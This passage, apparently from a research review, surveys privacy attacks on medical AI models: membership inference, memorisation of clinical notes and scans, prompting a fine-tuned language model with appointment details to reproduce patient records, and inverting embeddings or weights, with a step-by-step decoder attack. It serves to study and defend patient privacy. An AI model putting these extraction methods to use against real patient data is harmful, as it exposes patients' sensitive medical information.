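The guarantee also limits AUC. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) gives a ceiling of Φ(μ ÷ √2) for a version of differential privacy in which the attacker's task is never easier than telling apart two bell curves whose means are μ standard deviations apart. This is the record-level formula with both standard deviations set to 1. The paper also stresses that a membership attack can measure exposure but can't establish that a model is differentially private, since an attack may fail simply because it is a poor one.

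#### Protecting a record or protecting a patient

The definition above protects one record, but a patient may have several. If someone has five scans in the training data and each is protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for all five is only ε = 5. Patients in the mammography dataset contributed between 18 and 19 images on average, so record-level protection at ε = 1 guarantees the average patient almost no privacy.

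Knolle and colleagues tested record-level protection on the electrocardiograms and mammograms. Smaller values of ε reduced the risk to patients, and in most cases every patient, even those with many records, stayed below the AUC ceiling for a single record. But at ε = 1, some patients exceeded it. The team had expected this because the ceiling doesn't apply to several records combined. Choosing each patient's highest score may also have pushed a few above the ceiling.

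The remedy is patient-level protection, which caps the combined influence of all the records a patient contributed. It usually requires more noise for the same ε. Developers must also know which records belong to the same person, so they can't use it on datasets without patient identifiers, such as the skin images.

Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite recent studies in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Jebreel and colleagues maintain that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful and adds a lot of computation. The loss of accuracy is likely to be larger for a hospital with 4,000 scans than for a university with several hundred thousand, because the same amount of noise has a larger effect when there are fewer records. It may also be largest for rare diseases,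 since the method deliberately limits what a model can learn from one unusual patient.

#### Patients in the pre-training data

Private fine-tuning gives no guarantee to the university's patients. If the hospital fine-tunes the encoder at ε = 1, the guarantee limits how much any one of the hospital's scans can influence the finished model. It doesn't limit what the model reveals about the university's patients, because the encoder was trained on their data before fine-tuning. When Abascal and colleagues attacked privately fine-tuned models, they could still detect membership in the pre-training data.

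The university could have protected these patients by using differential privacy during pre-training. The hospital can't add that protection for them after the university has published the checkpoint, and an attacker can test the original checkpoint instead of the hospital's version.

Some of the hospital's own patients may have the same problem. Abascal and colleagues describe a person whose record is in both the pre-training and fine-tuning datasets, with ε = 0.5 for fine-tuning. If the record entered only once, during fine-tuning, an attacker with a 1% false positive rate could detect that person at most 1.7% of the time. A patient who had the same X-ray in both the university's archive and the hospital's could be far more exposed than the hospital's ε suggests.

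## Patient records memorised by clinical models

Memorisation can expose a patient record the attacker has never seen, whereas membership inference confirms that a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. If a model has memorised details of a patient, someone who knows a little about that patient may be able to prompt the model for the rest.

### Why models store some records and not others

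A language model can predict most of the tokens in its training text from general patterns. Thousands of notes contain the phrase "denies chest pain", so a model can learn it without retaining anything about any one patient. But general patterns can't predict that a certain patient's daughter drove her to the clinic on 9 November, so a model can learn that detail only by storing something specific to it.

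Rare details are at particular risk of being memorised. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which general language models memorised rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text.

Repetition also increases memorisation, because each copy of a sentence pushes the weights in the same direction. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on medical records, that memorised records occurring several times in the data much more than others. Clinical notes contain a lot of repetition because clinicians often copy text from one visit's note into the next. The most exposed text is probably rare across patients but repeated within one patient's file, such as an unusual diagnosis that appears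 in every note for six years.

A model can memorise records well before it overfits. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a medical version of Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped training when accuracy peaked would still have released a model that reproduced parts of its training notes.

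### Memory or medical judgement

A model can predict a patient's diagnosis correctly by inferring it from symptoms, without having memorised the patient's record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues illustrate the difference in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old who has only high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that same patient had tuberculosis in the training data, since this would disclose their medical record.

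Testers can distinguish memorisation from general medical prediction by giving the model the same kind of prompt for patients who were not in its training data. If it predicts their diagnoses equally well, it is probably using general medical patterns. They can also change a detail that identifies the patient but has little medical relevance, and see whether the prediction disappears.

### Six tests for health-record models

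Tonekaboni and colleagues turned these ideas into six tests for models that process a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. They tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which can produce embeddings and predict the next codes in a history. The model was convenient to test because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, so they knew which patients' records it had used.

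| Test | What it asks | Result for EHRMamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely do the generated codes match the patient's real record? | Closer with longer prompts, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results |
| Sensitivity | Does the model generate a stigmatised diagnosis when the prompt contains no code directly related to it? | AUC of 0.55–0.62 from age alone and 0.72–0.75 from the first 50 codes |
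| Probing | Can a classifier find such a diagnosis in the patient's embedding? | AUC of about 0.5 |
| Membership | Does the model find its training records more predictable than other records? | A slight difference that was not statistically significant |
| Perturbation | Does a sensitive prediction disappear when the tester changes a personal detail, such as age? | Predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests general patterns |
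| Subgroup | Are patients over 85 or with rare diagnoses more exposed? | Two rare codes led to sensitive predictions, but both codes already implied the sensitive condition |

The sensitivity test's results are hard to interpret. The test flagged a patient when the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the histories the model generated. One flagged prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues accept that as medical reasoning. Another flagged prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited an emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its histories. They count this as a failure that needs further investigation, but heavy drinkers often fall, so the prediction could also be a reasonable inference.

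The membership test compared 10,000 training records with 10,000 records from outside the training set, using up to 1,024 tokens from each. An attacker who knew less about a patient would presumably have done worse. But because the test measured the difference between two large groups, it could have missed a few highly exposed patients.

#### A check with random labels

Any good predictive model improves with more information, so more accurate predictions from longer prompts don't establish memorisation. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, therefore ran their tests on both patients in the training data and patients held out of it. They trained a small model of about 50 million parameters on the coded histories of 228,508 people in MIMIC-IV.

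When continuing a patient's history, the model was at most 0.7 percentage points more accurate for training patients than for held-out patients. It was also no more likely to reveal that a training patient had depression. Given just enough of a history to identify a training patient with depression, it generated the diagnosis 16.4% of the time, compared with 16.8% for held-out patients with depression.

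Stibbe and colleagues then trained a second model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's history. Medical knowledge can't help a model predict random labels, so it could only beat chance by memorising them. The model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUC of 0.549, compared with 0.500 for held-out patients, which shows weak but real memorisation. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients recovered their labels almost perfectly, so the test could detect strong memorisation.

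### Language models trained on clinical notes

Free-text notes contain names, family stories and unusual phrases that coded histories leave out. The first studies of models trained on such notes, both from 2021, found limited leakage. Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it. Their simple probes extracted nothing meaningful, according to Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. Jagannatha and colleagues ran membership attacks on BERT and GPT-2 models. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* that leakage reached at most 7% and was greater in larger text-generating models.

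Nemecek and colleagues tested a newer model, Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data, and checked whether the training answers were more predictable to the model. This attack had an AUC of 0.539. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 1.46% of the training pairs, where guessing would detect 1%.

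A real attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording of a training question, so the team also had ChatGPT rephrase the pairs. The attack worked equally well, with an AUC of 0.540. Llemr may have retained some of the content of its training pairs rather than their wording. The two sets of questions may also have differed slightly in subject or difficulty, in which case part of this small signal would not come from memorisation.

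#### Completing a note from its opening

Li and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model the beginning of a training note and counted how often its continuation matched the real one for at least 30 consecutive tokens. Llama 3 did this in 2.3% of its outputs when prompted with the first 50 tokens, and in 28.2% when prompted with the first 500.

However, Llama 3 scored 7.2% on the longer prompts before it had trained on these notes. Those matches must come from standard phrases or from text that recurs within a note, so memorised patient records can't account for all of the 28.2%.

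The fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names could be those of doctors who signed reports, and a model can sometimes guess an age without having memorised it. Reviewers examined 200 outputs that overlapped with the source notes and found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance abuse, that fall outside the standard definition of an identifier. A hospital that uses similar software to remove identifiers before training may therefore leave some behind.

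#### What an appointment reminder can unlock

An attacker who has the first 500 tokens of a patient's note already knows a lot about the patient. In June 2026, Ronaghi and colleagues published an evaluation that starts from what various people might plausibly know about a patient. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 American family practices, and asked it to write notes about particular patients.

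The study looked for six sensitive items in the generated notes: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. For each one, it compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. The last column of the table gives the difference in AUC between the two groups, which is the part of the leakage that comes from training.

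| What the attacker knows | Mean AUC for training patients | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and a partial list of medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

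The last row contains no medical information, and billing staff, relatives or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know all of it. With those details, the AUC for training patients was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The HIV figure was 0.32 higher than for patients outside the training data, so the model did no better than chance on those patients.

The same details also made the model copy its training text. Of the notes it generated from them, 95.9% contained a passage of at least 30 tokens from the patient's real notes. These generated notes drew on an average of 2.81 different real notes, so details of one appointment could lead the model to reproduce text from others.

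Ronaghi and colleagues found that counting copied text can exaggerate the harm. Of the copied tokens, 36% came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Nearly half of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Counting copied text can also miss harm, because a model may reveal that a patient has HIV by naming a drug or paraphrasing a diagnosis. In one comparison, when the attacker also had the start of the latest note, the model copied more text but the AUC for HIV fell to 0.75.

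These results show what can happen rather than what usually does. The AUCs cover only the generated notes that referred to the diagnosis, on average about a third of them for HIV. The team chose only training patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left their names in the notes and tested the model without the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Removing names and dates of birth would remove the details the attacker used to single out a patient. Chatbot training might suppress the copying, but it might also make the model more likely to answer requests for private information.

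### Image models that memorise patients

Image classifiers can also memorise patients, but rarity is a poor predictor of which ones. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues audited fine-tuned medical image models. They trained two models that differed only in whether the training data included a particular image, then measured how much including it reduced the error on that image. They found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest class was not the most memorised.

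An image's appearance also affected memorisation. When the researchers removed the colour from one class of images in a dataset with equal-sized classes, that class's memorisation score rose from 0.004 to 0.480. When they did the same to two classes of similar rarity in another experiment, memorisation rose in one and fell in the other. A plausible explanation is that removing colour makes some images stand out but helps others blend in if their colour had made them distinctive. A patient with a rare disease that looks much the same in everyone may therefore be less exposed than a patient with a common disease but a very unusual scan.

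This helps explain why Knolle and colleagues found only a weak to moderate link between the size of a patient group and its exposure. It also means that collecting more scans of a rare disease may not protect a patient whose scan is unusual. Differential privacy at ε = 1 reduced leakage from the most memorised class by 90% while keeping accuracy usable on focused diagnostic tasks. The protection came from the added noise rather than from training only a small number of weights.

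An image generator that has memorised a scan can output it directly, whereas an attacker would need model inversion to recover the scan from a classifier, which outputs only a diagnosis.

#### Synthetic scans that copy real ones

Researchers often propose synthetic scans as a way to share medical data without exposing patients. Diffusion models generate many of these scans. They learn to remove noise from training images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. If the training set is small or training runs too long, the model may reproduce a scan it was trained on.

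Dar and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on CT, MRI and X-ray images for *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024). Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues report in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) that, in the 2026 journal version of that study, the models had memorised more than 37% of patients and nearly 70% of the synthetic images were copies. Other types of generator also copied patients, but the lower quality of their images made the copies harder to recognise.

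The rate at which models reproduce training images varies widely between types of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain images, human raters judged 90% of generated head CTs to be replicas, but only 10% of generated blood vessel images. Sick patients may also be more exposed than healthy people. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that synthetic tumours resembled training cases more closely than synthetic healthy anatomy did, perhaps because each tumour has an unusual shape and position.

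Copies are hard to find because a generator may shift, flip or blur a scan without changing the anatomy that identifies the patient. In September 2026, Scardace and colleagues presented DeepSSIM++, which converts scans into embeddings that are close together when the anatomy matches. They tested it on pairs of real and synthetic brain scans that three experts had labelled as unrelated, near-duplicates or exact duplicates.

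| Method | F1 on aligned scans | F1 after flips, rotations and contrast changes |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% |

DeepSSIM++ made about 200 million comparisons in 5 seconds, while the fastest version of SSIM took about 90 minutes. A hospital could therefore check every synthetic scan against every training scan before releasing a dataset. It would also have to inspect the near-duplicates, because DeepSSIM++ recognised only 58% of the altered exact copies as exact. The test covered single brain MRI slices, and other kinds of scan would need new thresholds.

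The study does not show how often generators copy patients' scans in practice, because Scardace and colleagues deliberately encouraged memorisation. They wanted plenty of copies to detect, so they duplicated training scans, trained for longer and gave each scan a unique caption.

### Do weak results mean that a model is safe?

A membership attack may fail because the attack itself is weak. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) ran several such attacks on one chest X-ray generator. A simple attack based on the model's error had an AUC of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Their own attack, which ignores the parts of an image that are very easy or very hard to reconstruct, reached 0.97.

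The generator was an easy target because it trained on about 3,600 X-rays for 300,000 steps of 64 images each, so it processed each X-ray roughly 5,000 times. Zhao and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.93 for brain MRI, but the non-members in that test came from a different hospital, which may have inflated the score. Still, the X-ray results varied so much between attacks that an auditor who tried only the first one would have found no risk.

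Prompts can make as much difference as the method of attack. If Ronaghi and colleagues had limited their prompts to age, occupation and family details, they would have concluded that their model revealed nothing about its patients. Scoring can also mislead. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), which concerns general models, describes a test that scored only the first 20 tokens and so missed a change in the last part of a planted secret. In another case, the test detected a change that was almost entirely in the ordinary text before the secret.

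By this standard, the Llemr result provides little evidence about safety. Nemecek and colleagues describe it as work in progress that does not include attacks using reference models or the model's weights. They also reported only averages over all the pairs.

The evidence for coded health-record models is better. Stibbe and colleagues showed that their random-label test could detect strong memorisation, and they found only a little in the model they audited. Such models may really be safer, since coded histories contain no names and the audited model was small. However, Li and colleagues found that memorisation increases with model size, so the result may not hold for larger health-record models.

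Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences between models. Aroua and colleagues compare one study in which membership attacks on small fine-tuned language models reached an AUC of about 0.9 with another in which attacks on large pre-trained models barely beat guessing. They attribute the gap mainly to the size and variety of the training data. A clinical model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes is more like the models in the first study, so reassuring results from large general models may not apply to it.

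### What remains after a hospital fine-tunes the model

A vendor may train a language model on one health system's notes, and another hospital may then fine-tune the model on its own notes. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the health system's records the final model can still reproduce.

The nearest evidence comes from public medical text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron-7B, a language model with further training on clinical guidelines and research papers, to answer medical exam questions. The share of its outputs that matched 50 consecutive tokens of a guideline was 8.9% before fine-tuning and 7.9% after.

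The study's headline figure is that up to 87% of memorised content remains after fine-tuning. This is the number of passages that both versions reproduced, divided by the number that either version did. The share of the original passages that survived is a more direct measure:

passages both versions reproduced ÷ all passages the original reproduced

With 500-token prompts, this is 87.2 ÷ (87.2 + 6.7), or 93%. With shorter prompts, it ranges from 71% to 83%.

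Memorised patient records might not survive fine-tuning as well as memorised guidelines. Guidelines often share standard wording, including a disclaimer that appeared repeatedly in Meditron's output, whereas a patient's note may have entered the training data only once. A second hospital's notes also resemble the first hospital's far more than exam questions resemble guidelines. Fine-tuning on them might overwrite the first hospital's records, or it might keep the model generating notes and so make those records easier to extract.

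Researchers with access to suitable notes could find out whether a second hospital's fine-tuning erases memorised records by running Ronaghi and colleagues' prompts for the same patients before and after it. Until someone does, a hospital should assume that the records remain in the model. Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't erase them, because an attacker who obtains the files can remove the added weights and query the original model.

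## Model inversion from outputs, embeddings and weights

An attacker has to infer patient data from the predictions, embeddings or weights of a classifier or an encoder, because these models can't write out a patient's record as a language model can.

### A genetic marker from a warfarin dose

Fredrikson and colleagues described the first medical case of model inversion in 2014, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*. They studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. People need very different doses, partly because of variants in the gene VKORC1. These variants explain about 27% of the variation in dose, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, so a good dosing model takes the patient's genotype as an input alongside facts such as age and weight. Fredrikson and colleagues used the model in reverse to predict a patient's genotype from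 the patient's background and stable dose.

Suppose an invented patient takes 15 mg a week. The attacker knows everything the model needs except the genotype, which can be GG, AG or AA. They enter each genotype in turn with the patient's other details and note the dose the model recommends. The further that dose is from 15 mg, the less likely the genotype. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, the fit is:

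fit = exp(−(15 − recommended dose)² ÷ (2 × 10²))

| Genotype | Share of similar people | Recommended weekly dose | Fit with 15 mg | Share × fit | Probability for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 35% | 40 mg | 0.04 | 0.015 | 5% |
| AG | 45% | 30 mg | 0.32 | 0.146 | 43% |
| AA | 20% | 20 mg | 0.88 | 0.176 | 52% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of all three. AA was the least common genotype among similar people but is now the most likely one for this patient, although an attacker who guessed it would still be wrong almost half the time.

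### What the attacker could have worked out anyway

One objection is that this attacker has mostly learned general pharmacology. The US Food and Drug Administration added VKORC1 to warfarin's label in 2007, seven years before the attack. Anyone with a published dosing formula could make the same inference, even about patients whose records were not in the training data, so deleting a patient's record from that data would do little to protect them.

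*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) offers a way to judge such cases by listing what the attacker already knew and what the model revealed. The warfarin attacker already knew the dose and several personal facts, and the model improved the attacker's guess. In one of the paper's scenarios, by contrast, a user who knows nothing about a patient gets a near-copy of that patient's brain scan from an image generator.

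The objection is right about where the information comes from, but the patient's private information is revealed either way. The source matters most when choosing a defence. Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop their attack, but in simulated trials, the privacy budgets that stopped it exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. This would be expected if the attack uses the same link between gene and dose that makes the model useful, because noise that hides the link from an attacker also makes the model less useful to the doctor.

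### Pictures from predictions

Attackers can also invert an image classifier by starting with random pixels and adjusting them until the model is confident that the picture shows, for example, pneumonia. The resulting image shows what the model treats as typical pneumonia, which may blend features from thousands of patients. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) notes that attacks of this kind recover only a few training samples per class. Classes with very few patients, such as rare diseases, are presumably at more risk.

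A prediction contains very little information about the scan it was made from. "Pneumonia: 0.87" is one number, while a small greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel values. An embedding of 768 numbers gives an attacker much more information about the scan.

### Embeddings and trained decoders

A hospital might keep embeddings in a search index, or send them to a research partner in place of the scans. An attacker who obtains them can train a decoder, a model that turns an embedding back into an input:

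1. The attacker downloads the encoder that the hospital used.
2. They run a large number of public scans through it, which gives them pairs of scans and embeddings.
3. They train the decoder on these pairs until its output resembles the original scans.
4. They give the decoder the hospital's embeddings.

A public encoder makes the second step easy, because the attacker can produce as many pairs as they like on their own computer without querying the hospital's system.

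Keeping the encoder on a company's server makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, attacked four models that turn electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into embeddings. They assumed the attacker could send only a limited number of queries. Their method trains an imitation of the encoder on the answers to those queries, then uses the imitation to produce more pairs of ECGs and embeddings for training the decoder.

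Lee and colleagues tested whether the reconstructed signals still revealed heart disease by running the same classifiers on them and on the originals. For one of the four models, 1,000 queries were enough for the classifiers to reach 99.6% of their AUC on the originals. This measures harm better than waveform similarity does, because a slightly distorted ECG can still reveal an irregular heartbeat.

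#### DNA

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) applies the same idea to genetic data. In its scenario, an attacker intercepts embeddings and their labels, such as diagnoses, that one institution sends to another. Each embedding represents a short stretch of DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T. The model produces a list of numbers for each small piece of the stretch, and the institution shares only the average of these lists.

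The average can still contain information about the order of the letters, because a model of this kind computes each letter's list from both that letter and the letters around it.

Kreuer and colleagues trained a decoder for each of three public DNA models, using the human reference genome. They scored each reconstruction by the minimum number of letter changes, insertions and deletions needed to match the real sequence. A similarity of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0.68 for a 100-letter sequence means about 32 corrections. Random guessing scored 0.34 to 0.44, depending on sequence length.

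| Model | Similarity at 10 letters | Similarity at 100 letters | Lengths with similarity above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | Up to 40 letters |
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 15 to 50 letters |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | None |

Evo 2 did unusually badly at 10 letters but was almost perfect at 15. Kreuer and colleagues suspect that the way the model processes the edges of a sequence distorts very short ones.

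Most human DNA is the same in everyone, so a perfect copy of a short stretch may not identify anyone. The team therefore tried to pick out one person among 1,000 using reconstructed 25-letter stretches. The table gives the smallest number of stretches, among the numbers tested, that identified the right person at least 99% of the time. "Variable" stretches contain a position where people commonly differ.

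| Model | Variable stretches, positions known | Random stretches, positions known | Variable stretches, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 32 | 512 | 64 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 32 | 512 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 256 | 4,096 | Never reached 50% |

DNABERT-2's reconstructions were poor, but a few hundred of them together still identified people when the attacker knew which part of the genome each came from, because each added a little identifying information.

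This attacker needs the DNA of all 1,000 candidates, and the target has to be among them. The attacker therefore already has the target's genome, but a match can reveal other information about that person. If the intercepted embeddings belong to a study of inherited heart disease, for example, a match links the diagnosis to a named person. The published examples of short DNA embeddings come from research pipelines, and Kreuer and colleagues don't know of a service that releases such embeddings for patients.

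### Matching patients without reconstructing anything

An attacker who has another scan of the same patient does not need the decoder. They can compute that scan's embedding with the same public encoder and look for the closest embedding in the leaked set. If the attacker's scan is labelled with the patient's name, the match links that name to the leaked record.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five public encoders and two datasets of repeated brain scans. OASIS-2 contains 150 people, usually scanned a year or more apart. MIRIAD contains 69 people, with more scans each, some only two weeks apart. The researchers compared each scan with all the others and checked whether the closest came from the same person. They also trained a classifier to predict a patient's sex from the embedding. The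 table gives the results for OASIS-2 first and MIRIAD second.

| Encoder | Closest scan is the same person | Sex predicted correctly (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92%, 99% | 68%, 69% |
| DINO-ViT | 82%, 97% | 79%, 87% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66%, 97% | 70%, 78% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58%, 97% | 91%, 95% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14%, 78% | 86%, 89% |
| Guessing | 0.7%, 1.4% | 50%, 50% |

None of these encoders was trained to recognise people, and DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs rather than medical images. SAM-Med3D, which outlines organs, gave the most protection against matching but revealed patients' sex more reliably than three of the other four. A hospital that chose an encoder based on one privacy test could therefore get one that does badly on another.

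The setting made the attack easier because every scan had a true match in the set, and the attacker had to search only 150 people rather than a hospital archive. The high scores on MIRIAD may also be partly due to the short gaps between scans and the large number of scans per person.

#### Is the encoder to blame?

Much of this identifying information was already in the scans. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, with an AUC of 0.994. In *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, one slice identified more than 96% of people among 5,770 candidates. Bajar and colleagues matched brains almost as well, and on MIRIAD slightly better, using just 15 anatomical measurements and no pre-trained encoder. Encoders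 therefore retain identifying information rather than create it, which matters if a hospital treats embeddings as anonymous.

In 2025, Nebbia and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that embeddings from medical image models could be used to find other images of the same patient in retinal photographs, retinal cross-sections and chest X-rays. Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained the result, rather than anything special about the models. Almost any measure of similarity will pair two photographs taken in the same sitting. Bajar and colleagues, who recount the exchange, excluded 185 MIRIAD scans taken back to back in the same session, so this criticism applies less to their results.

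The press mostly learned of the issue from a third article in the same journal, a March 2026 commentary by Santos and colleagues on earlier work. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* mistakenly calls the commentary a new study and quotes it as giving "re-identification rates up to 94 per cent" for retinal images. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* gives 94% as the accuracy of predicting demographic traits and treats re-identification as a separate finding. These are very different claims, so the 94% needs checking against the 2025 study before anyone repeats it as a re-identification rate.

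In their commentary, Santos and colleagues rightly argue that knowing someone's age, sex and ethnicity rarely identifies them, but these traits can be sensitive in themselves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model's embeddings encode sex, age and race more accurately than radiologists can judge them. Santos and colleagues also consider linkage unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". This is reassuring about accidental linkage, but an attacker acts deliberately, and a second scan from another clinic may be all the auxiliary data they need.

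One possible defence is to remove identifying information from an embedding or image. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning* cites work that weakened identity signals in retinal images while preserving signs of disease. The brain results are a reason to test such methods against several attacks, since an embedding that no longer matches a patient's other scans may still reveal the patient's sex.

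### Training images from a model's weights

In the third route, an attacker who has the weights of the hospital's classifier tries to recover the scans it was trained on, without needing a leaked embedding or another scan of the patient. Oz and colleagues did this in two steps with ordinary photographs.

The first step recovers embeddings. They used small classifiers with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained on the embeddings from a public encoder. For certain networks, long training brings the weights close to a state in which:

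θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)

Here θ is the set of all the classifier's weights, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of training image *i*, and *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class. The term ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) is the direction of weight change that would most increase the classifier's output for that image, and λᵢ is how much the image contributes. The weights are thus a sum of contributions from the training images. The attacker fills the right-hand side with random guesses and adjusts them until the sum matches the real weights. Some of the guesses end up close to real training embeddings.

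In the second step, the attacker turns those embeddings into images. For most of the encoders, this means searching for an image that the public encoder maps to nearly the same embedding.

The public encoder helps the attacker recover an image's embedding and then reconstruct the image from it. Because the hospital has trained only a small classifier on top of the encoder, the attacker first has to recover 768 numbers per image, rather than the 150,528 in a small colour picture. The attacker can then run each candidate picture through the encoder and compare the result with the recovered embedding.

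Oz and colleagues trained their classifiers on 100 photographs of food, or of animals and plants, and recovered recognisable versions of many of them. The best reconstructions came from two older encoders, ViT and DINO, while DINOv2 was harder to invert. For CLIP, they used an image generator, which often produced the right kind of object but not the original photograph.

In the main experiments, the team used the real training images to choose which guesses to turn into pictures, which an attacker couldn't do. They then found that good guesses tend to cluster, so an attacker can instead pick one guess from each of the largest clusters. Turning a guess into a picture took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 25,000 guesses would have taken 17 months, while one from each of 45 clusters would take less than a day.

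The images closest to the boundary between two classes were the easiest to recover. In a pneumonia model, those would be the ambiguous scans.

#### Sixteen medical and general models

*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether the attack works on medical images. It covered twelve medical encoders, four general ones and seven datasets of X-rays, pathology slides and eye images. On average, X-ray embeddings were easier to recover than those of pathology slides or eye images. But in the second step, none of the recovered embeddings led to a recognisable image, and the researchers rated the current risk as low.

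Several things could explain the difference from the food and wildlife photographs. Oz and colleagues' target images vary widely, so a blurry reconstruction with the right colours and shapes is recognisable as a particular plate of pasta. Chest X-rays all look alike to an untrained eye, and a rough reconstruction loses the fine detail that distinguishes one patient from another. Researchers also developed the inversion methods on natural images, and the generator used for CLIP produces natural images, so better tools for medical images might improve the results.

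An unrecognisable image may still be a privacy risk. *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques* warns that even a blurry scan might identify someone with a rare tumour. An attacker who recovers an accurate embedding may not need an image, because they could match the embedding against scans they hold, as Bajar and colleagues did with leaked embeddings. X-rays would be the obvious place to test this.

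#### Why linear probing stops the attack

Linear probing stopped the complete attack in every case in the sixteen-model study, which calls it a "future-proof" defence. The equation above suggests why. A linear classifier has no hidden layer, so each image's contribution is simply its embedding, and the equation becomes:

*w* = Σ λᵢ yᵢ *x*ᵢ

The attacker sees only *w*, a list of 768 numbers that is the sum of many patients' embeddings. Countless sets of embeddings have the same sum, so the attacker can't tell from *w* alone which set produced it. By contrast, the classifiers that Oz and colleagues attacked had about 384,000 weights, five times the number of values in the 100 embeddings they were trying to recover.

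If this explanation is right, better inversion tools won't overcome the defence, because the missing information isn't in the weights. A classifier that depended on only one or two patients would be an exception. By the same counting, 4,000 scans should probably be harder to recover than 100, even from a classifier with a hidden layer, although Oz and colleagues' main tests used only 100 images.

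Linear probing protects only against this route. It does not protect embeddings that the hospital stores or shares, and Askari and Golnari's membership attacks still had some success against linear classifiers.

### Differential privacy against reconstruction

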